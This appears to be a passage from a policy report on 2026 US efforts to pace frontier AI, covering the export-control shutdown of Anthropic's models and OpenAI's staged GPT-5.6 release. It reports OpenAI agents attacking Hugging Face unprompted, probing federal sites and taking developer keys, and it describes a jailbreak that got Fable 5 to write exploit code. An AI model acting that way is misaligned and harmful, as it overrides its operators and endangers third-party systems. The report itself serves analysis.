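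Negotiators would also have to decide what to limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. This works only if companies can't escape the limit by relabelling their work and reasonable experts mostly agree on what counts. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrow definition that leaves safety work alone, because counting everything a company does, though simplest, would also limit its safety research. In doubtful cases, their definition treats an activity as raising capabilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures an inspector might use: the share of AI research that AI does itself, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing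 power.

In the race model, inspections can make the race more dangerous by revealing how strong each rival is, but the effect is small because developers already know a good deal about their own abilities. In the worked case, going from private to shared knowledge raises the risk only from 50 to 52 per cent, and with less hostility it lowers the risk slightly. An agreement that held the teams to a safer level of caution would reduce the risk by far more than inspections might add. Verification is difficult, but that is a stronger reason to start with modest limits than to refuse to negotiate.

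### The dispute of 2026

These arguments became a public dispute in the summer. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, his co-founder at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) gives a later count of 1,224 signatories.

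The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown but did not yet ask for one, and they said the race kept anyone from creating that option alone. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes them as writing that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the leading developers as converging on the view that a slowdown might soon be necessary, though none could risk slowing down alone.

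Amodei went further on 12 September, giving two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models now. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its successors. The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and negotiations with authoritarian governments. He wanted to give companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to confirm it, but not to halt training.

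Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call. Garekar reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated that they agreed. Support from competitors is some evidence that Amodei was not simply seeking an advantage over them, although they might all gain from rules that kept out newcomers.

Trump rejected the idea the next day. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said negative forces were raising dangers that would never happen. On 14 September he repeated the word "hoax" in a phone call to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, during a conference in Los Angeles.

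Amodei had also asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which can treat an agreement between competitors to hold back their products as illegal collusion. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote on 13 September that he supported any developers that wanted to slow down, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that the companies had a selfish motive, since they could face enormous liability for a damaging cyberattack. Having left his post, Sacks could neither grant nor refuse an exemption. His answer also overlooks the legal difficulty that companies may well need permission to agree to stop together, even though each could stop alone without it.

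Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made much the same argument on Fox News on 20 September. According to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, he said that a company which believed its technology was unsafe could simply stop and did not need anyone to force it. He added that the government had enough tools to deal with such problems and had used them before.

He advises each company to slow down while its rivals carry on, which is what Trump refuses to ask of the country. From the government's point of view this is consistent, because if Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would keep the American lead. But this also means the advice does little for safety, because the AI that Anthropic feared would still arrive, perhaps a little later and from a developer that worried less.

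### The summit, OpenAI's pauses and the limits proposed in November

Later that week Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. The White House said on 25 September that the two countries would open a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) noted that Beijing did not immediately comment and that Xi had said AI must develop under human control. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments was to meet by November.

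Neither arrangement limits what either country may build. A channel for incidents could still make the race safer by keeping either country from mistaking an accident with an AI agent for an attack, and regular talks might in time reduce enmity in the race model's sense. After the meeting, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The same day, OpenAI said that it had paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The announcement came within hours of the company's disclosure that its agents had acted in unexpected ways while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case they found keys that software developers use to reach Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another they took freely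 available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI had paused once before, in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, and it expected to do so again. It later said the September pause ran from 20 September to 1 October.

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop briefly without anybody's permission, as Sacks and Kratsios said, but they are poor evidence that it could stop for long. Losing less than two weeks is a small setback in a race where leads last for months, and OpenAI stopped to repair its own containment, which it had commercial reasons to do.

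In November the companies turned to a way of setting common limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki wanted to base them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a random choice among eight words. Each developer would promise not to go below a given perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Because each would make its promise individually, the scheme might raise fewer antitrust problems than a joint agreement.

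Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each further step. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right that the proposal sets no final ceiling, but it could still slow development considerably if the safeguards were hard to demonstrate and someone other than the developer judged them.

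Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In an unusual step for a competitor, he published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work on shared ones. But he warned that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity is measured after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches the model, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore use reinforcement learning to keep improving the skills that worry security officials.

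Amodei had meanwhile moved from voluntary promises towards law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these included a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. A law would bind developers that never signed a letter, but it would not bind China, so the American companies' agreement about how to slow down did not answer Trump's main objection.

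### Refusing a general slowdown while ordering specific ones

A government that accepts the race argument can still restrict the release of particular models. This need not make it lose ground to a rival, because the developer keeps working on the next model. In the race model's terms, the leader's c does not change. If the restriction also keeps Chinese companies from copying the model through customer accounts, it may even lengthen the lead.

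Narrow measures are also easier to take under existing law. Garekar points out that the White House had to use export controls in June because the United States has no law specifically about AI safety. Officials could use their existing powers against two models, but a general slowdown would probably need a new statute from a divided Congress.

The dangers can also differ. The hoax Trump spoke of was robots taking over the world. The June order arose from a fear that people would get around two models' safeguards and use the models for hacking. An official can consistently worry about such hacking while dismissing a robot takeover. That distinction became harder to maintain over the summer, when AI agents reached real systems without a human attacker directing them. On 19 September, Trump himself announced a new force to coordinate the response to AI that gets out of control.

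The two positions conflict when a restriction reduces the United States' lead. A pause in cryptography research would do so unless China's quickest way to get the findings was to steal them. The June order was also hard to reconcile with the government's determination to win, because it took access away from American customers and some of Anthropic's own staff.

A government that refuses a general slowdown because of China cannot also cite China to justify a restriction that sets back an American developer and leaves Chinese ones untouched. It has to show that the particular danger was serious enough to outweigh that setback. The conflict between refusing the slowdown and imposing the restriction does not prove that officials are hiding their reasons.

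## How an instruction binds a developer

The United States has no federal law on AI safety, so officials who want to hold back a developer must either use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose or ask the company to cooperate. Such laws are strongest against foreigners and weakest against research inside an American company, which helps explain why officials in 2026 relied on requests more often than orders.

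### The legal powers

| Instrument | Who can use it | What it can stop | Reasons officials must give | Secrecy | How a developer can fight it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Transfers abroad, or to foreigners in the United States | A stated risk, often in a few words | Officials need not publish a letter to one company | Appeal inside the department; limited court review |
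| Emergency economic powers | President | Dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | A declared emergency, with reports to Congress | The declaration is public; the evidence may be classified | Federal court |
| Defense Production Act | President and the agencies he chooses | Very little directly | A link to national defence | Details may be classified | Federal court |
| Invention secrecy order | Patent office, when a defence agency asks | Disclosure of an invention in a patent application | The agency's opinion that disclosure would harm security | Yes | Appeal to the Commerce Secretary; claim for compensation |
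| Government purchasing | Any agency that buys AI | Nothing directly; the developer loses business | A written finding, if the agency excludes a supplier as a security risk | Partly | Contract protest or lawsuit |

Export controls affect a developer's internal work the most. Under Commerce Department regulations, which rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, employs a French engineer in California on a work visa. If she reads controlled source code at her desk, Larkfield has exported it to France. The rule would not apply if she were a permanent US resident.

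The rule matters only if Larkfield needs a licence to send that technology to France, and the department can impose that requirement overnight. In an "is-informed" letter, it tells a single company that it now needs a licence for particular transfers because they carry an unacceptable risk of, for example, helping a foreign intelligence service. The department does not have to consult the public first. The company can normally reveal the letter, as the chip designer Nvidia did in 2022 and 2025 when such letters stopped some of its sales to China. Anyone who wilfully ignores such a letter risks up to 20 years in prison.

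The 2018 act also exempts these decisions from the ordinary court review of whether an agency acted reasonably. A developer can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute. The second argument has some force when the order covers a model hosted on the developer's computers, because customers normally see neither its source code nor its weights. Officials could reply that the model's answers may convey controlled technology. Before the June order to Anthropic, the nearest precedent was a January 2025 rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, days before companies had to comply.

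The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. A president could use it to stop a developer from serving Chinese customers, but could hardly use it to stop the developer's American staff from studying encryption. The act also exempts "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and a developer would surely argue that a model's answers are information too. Presidents have not yet used the act on models, but since January 2025 rules under it have restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies.

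The Defense Production Act of 1950 is better suited to speeding a company up than to slowing it down. It lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and demand information from industry. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the act to make developers of the largest models report on their training runs, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need approval. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms. Officials might in theory slow a developer by filling its data centres with priority government work, though no such attempt is publicly known.

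The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers technical findings, but only if somebody has filed a patent application. Larkfield could avoid it by keeping a new method of attacking ciphers as a trade secret. An order under the Act forbids disclosure but does not stop the research. It lasts for up to a year, and the agency can renew it. The patent office has long issued such orders, some of them on cryptography. No order against a frontier AI developer has become public, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since the recipient could not talk about the invention.

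An agency that buys AI can write conditions into a contract or decline to renew it. A defence procurement law also lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a risk to the supply chain. The Pentagon must make a written finding and notify Congress, but it can limit what it discloses about its reasons. The main example involving a frontier developer is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as such a risk, which followed a dispute over military use, not a refusal to hold a model back. The same pressure would work on a developer that launched a model against officials' wishes.

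### The June order and the August framework

The voluntary system began on 5 May, when the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed.

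The executive order of 2 June built a larger scheme around such testing, and its text in the Federal Register leaves officials considerable freedom. Its promise of no mandatory licence covers only what the section on frontier models authorises, and another clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department therefore did not violate the order when it used export controls against Anthropic ten days later, although this made the word "voluntary" harder to believe. The order also gives nobody a right to sue over it. If officials tested Larkfield's model for 60 days, Larkfield could not ask a court to enforce the order's 30-day limit.

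The 30 days end on the day a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", not at its public launch. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal analysis, points out that the order does not define these partners or limit how long they may have the model before everyone else. A model could stay with these partners indefinitely if the developer agreed. The order also does not specify when the 30 days begin, what would justify more time or what happens when they run out. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer could release the model by default. That would be a considerable safeguard, because officials who wanted a longer delay would have to act openly.

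The order required several agencies to design the details with the developers, and they finished in early August. The White House did not publish the resulting framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official conceded that the framework was not classified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still described it as unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders therefore know about the framework only from people who attended meetings about it.

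According to accounts reported by Axios on 4 August, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the government's review, the models must be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can access them and detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly finished. This makes the tests more realistic, but a developer will have spent most of the money for a model before it hears an objection.

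The framework leaves out open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. That is a large gap if the aim is to keep hacking tools from criminals. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) mentions other measures officials have considered against these models, including a trade blacklist and a public NSA warning.

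Even the participants have trouble consulting the rules. They had sent back changes to a draft, but officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version when presenting it in August. Axios reported in September that companies were essentially relying on memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". A developer that can't check a rule has good reason to ask officials before it acts, so the vagueness gives officials more influence than a clear rule would.

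### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which Trump posted on his social media site. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" and to hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board will evaluate the reports of its internal and external auditors. The accord adds that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of these measures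 or had promised them before.

None of these promises would by itself delay a model. If an auditor found that Larkfield's controls were failing, the auditor would tell the company's directors, who would decide what to do. The directors could not easily ignore that information later, but they also answer for the company's revenue. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the summer's hacking incidents.

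Deadlines have since made the promises easier to check. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. A public promise can also have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue over false statements. A developer that falsely claimed to have an independent audit could face both.

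### Why companies obey requests

OpenAI complied with the request to limit GPT-5.6 but did not welcome it. Altman began his public announcement of the request with "Bad news", and RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

The most obvious reason for a developer to comply is fear of something worse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every future frontier model. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already concluded in June that the voluntary order was really an involuntary approval system. Agreement across the political divide makes the criticism more credible, but neither paper's argument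 shows that an official threatened OpenAI.

Federal contracts give companies another reason to comply. TechTarget questioned whether the scheme would be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or are bidding to do so. Complying may also cost less than suing. OpenAI's restriction lasted about two weeks, and a developer that sued over such a short delay might not win until it was already free to launch.

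Just Security argues that leading developers may also gain from the arrangement, because they can use it to borrow the government's authority, help write the rules and keep out competitors. Some evidence supports this. The three largest laboratories commented on a draft of the framework, while Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller ones were unhappy about being left out. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. OpenAI's complaint in June does not contradict its support for regulation, since it could sincerely want a public rule and still dislike a private request.

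A government that can delay a launch can ask for something in return for allowing it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that officials could extract concessions that restrict speech. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving a friendly political party early access to a model and denying it to the party's opponents. Both organisations are warning about what the system permits, and neither documents a case of it happening.

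### Persuasion, coercion and the British testers

American law lets officials persuade companies but not coerce them into suppressing speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for the young. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited a distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. He withdrew the books. The Supreme Court held that the commission's actions were unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats".

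The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously allowed the case to proceed. They held that an official may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but may not threaten a company to punish or suppress the group's speech. Courts consider the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the company took the message as a threat and whether the official mentioned consequences, but no single factor is decisive.

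Such claims are hard to win. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sued over federal pressure on the companies that had removed their posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the users had not shown that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were likely to cause them further harm.

A White House request in September shows how hard these tests are to apply to AI. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI, the British testing institute, until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was because "they're American companies", and described it as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic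 appears to have agreed. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the company kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and announced that it was working with the government to widen access.

The reported wording contains no threat. The cyber director's office does not issue export licences, although *Bantam Books* shows that an official can coerce without formal power. The best argument for coercion is that the Commerce Department could in principle repeat its June order to keep another Anthropic model from British officials. Anthropic had good reason to remember this, whether or not anyone mentioned it.

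Even so, a court would probably treat the request as lawful persuasion on the facts now public. Both Supreme Court cases concern attempts to suppress speech, whereas the official here gave a security reason for deciding who should test a model first. Judges have not settled whether a model is speech, let alone whether lending one to a foreign tester is. A company would have a stronger claim if officials used threats to stop it from publishing research, which the First Amendment plainly protects.

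AISI later published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it did get access to OpenAI's models. That is consistent with a request for delay rather than a permanent ban, but it does not show how long AISI waited or whether American testers went first. The framework is unpublished, and Conner lists as an open question whether it prevents sharing with foreign governments.

### Fewer public tests

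The request to withhold models from AISI mattered more because CAISI, the American testing centre, had already become less open. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, summarising a Wall Street Journal story).

On 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he accepts that the NSA should deal with the security risks, but points out that CAISI's public reports had compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. CAISI's last evaluation of a DeepSeek model had come out on 1 May. A halt meant to protect American security could therefore also deprive American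 companies of warnings about Chinese products.

Officials have a reasonable argument for keeping some results secret, since attackers could learn from a detailed report which model to use and for what. That justifies removing details or waiting until the flaws are fixed, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold a general score. Without a score, a researcher who doubts the stated reason for a restriction has to trust either the government or the developer, which has its own interest in the answer.

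CAISI's independence also came into question. In the spring its new director, Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, left after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Burns was pushed out. By November the centre had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

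Informal reporting to the White House may leave few records of who asked for what. If CAISSI's staff know that the officials who favour a restriction will see their findings first, they may soften a result that undermines it. Outsiders could notice this if the findings were published, so the halt to public reports makes the informal reporting more worrying. Still, the White House has a legitimate interest in hearing about a dangerous model quickly, and informal reporting does not prove that anyone changed a test result.

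### How China directs its AI companies

China has a more formal system for controlling AI before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. "Security" here includes political content, so the rules cover much that the American tests do not. The best-documented Chinese instructions on security grounds in 2025 and 2026 were issued outside this system and concerned people, chips and ownership.

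In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The American rule on deemed exports has a similar purpose, but it restricts what a company may show to foreigners rather than where its own people may travel.

In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible security weaknesses in its H20 chip, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. These directions probably slowed some Chinese developers, since Nvidia's chips were better suited to much of their work than domestic ones. The directions also helped Chinese chip makers, so outsiders found it as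 hard to separate security from other motives as they do with instructions from Washington.

The clearest formal order concerned Manus, an AI agent company that was founded by Chinese engineers and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. China's commerce ministry announced a review in January 2026, and in April the body that examines foreign investments for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Such decisions are final under China's Foreign Investment Law. By contrast, an American developer that receives an export-control letter can challenge it in court, though only in limited ways, and can publicly criticise the government while complying, as Anthropic did in June.

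## The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, three days before the government acted. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to a few vetted organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets defenders find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

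Officials already distrusted the way Anthropic was running that programme. It had begun in April with 12 American partners and an earlier version of Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that the administration later approved 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic then added about 50 others. One of those additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it threatened export controls over a case of this kind a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn the access without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

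### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026).

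The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. Officials say they spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and that Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and would not explain the threat. People close to the company say it had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

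Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm, about a day after Jassy's call. By about 10pm both models were offline.

### Why a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

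Blocking customers abroad would not have been enough, because a "foreign person" could be in Chicago on a work visa, using an American bank's account. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to find out the citizenship or residence status of each user, not just each paying customer. The order took effect immediately, so the only quick way to be sure of obeying it was to turn the models off.

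The order also covered foreign staff at Anthropic itself, where many foreign-born employees needed the models for their work.

The shutdown also affected the government. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some NSA analysts learned they would lose the model, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements. They lost access because the supplier had withdrawn the model, not because the order barred American officials from using it. An American official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weak points, had been using Mythos through Glasswing. The official also said that Senator Mark Warner had misunderstood this work, which was an authorised test, when he made the widely repeated remark that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified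 systems" within hours. Even by the official's account, the order interrupted work that was making American systems safer.

### How serious the weakness was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the weakness narrow and the flaws minor and already known. When the company later ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

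An administration official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because they fell short of the bar that Mythos had set. This answers Anthropic's objection only if the jailbreak gave users Mythos's full abilities, because an attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 to get what a weaker model supplies freely. Officials might instead have reasoned that one hole in the safeguards made others likely, and Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak. But that concern applies to every developer's safeguards, and Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

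Outsiders could check part of this. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and found the government's response "way out of line" with its contents. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and saw no risk beyond those posed by other public models (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On 14 June he and more than 100 other security experts and executives asked the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, their letter described models of the Mythos class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The comparison between models matters more than the number of signatures, because anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it.

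The government's evidence is harder to assess. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, and in S&P Global's account (2026) he gave no results. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the company is reporting their view accurately, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that had alarmed the White House. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument.

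Officials may have been concerned about Chinese access as well as jailbreaking. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported that they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. That would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, and why the NSA wanted controls before anybody had tested Fable 5's safeguards in public. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

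Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's legal basis for the restriction was a rule about military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but that he applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications and might have questioned the mismatch, but Kessler said a letter of this type did not need their approval.

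### The return of the models

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce officials on 15 June. The talks had stalled by the next day, according to Herrera and Nolan.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress". He allowed it to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This made some sense, because the government had checked the organisations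 that would use Mythos 5.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" fits poorly with the administration's executive order, which had presented government testing as voluntary four weeks earlier.

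### The request to OpenAI

On Wednesday 24 June, while Anthropic's restrictions were still in force, Altman told OpenAI staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a small group of partners. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the request came out of conversations with the White House's cyber and science offices.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. They received GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three new models, and the two cheaper ones. In a staff memo obtained by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company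 later described the process as sending names and receiving feedback. It is therefore unclear whether an official could veto a customer, though Altman evidently thought so.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. It also gave reasons to think the danger was limited. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical" for hacking ability, but acknowledged that such tests can't anticipate every way people might combine a model with other tools.

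OpenAI made the model generally available on Thursday 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026). The restriction had lasted 13 days. It harmed OpenAI much less than the order harmed Anthropic, because nothing already built on GPT-5.6 stopped working.

The request is also evidence that officials were applying something like a general rule. On the weekend of Anthropic's shutdown, an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. By OpenAI's own figures, Sol performed about as well as the April version of Mythos on one hacking test. Officials who cared only about punishing Anthropic would have had no reason to delay its main competitor. The administration treated the two companies differently, but OpenAI had shown officials its model before launch and agreed to wait, whereas Anthropic had refused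 to withdraw a model already on sale.

### How others read the two actions

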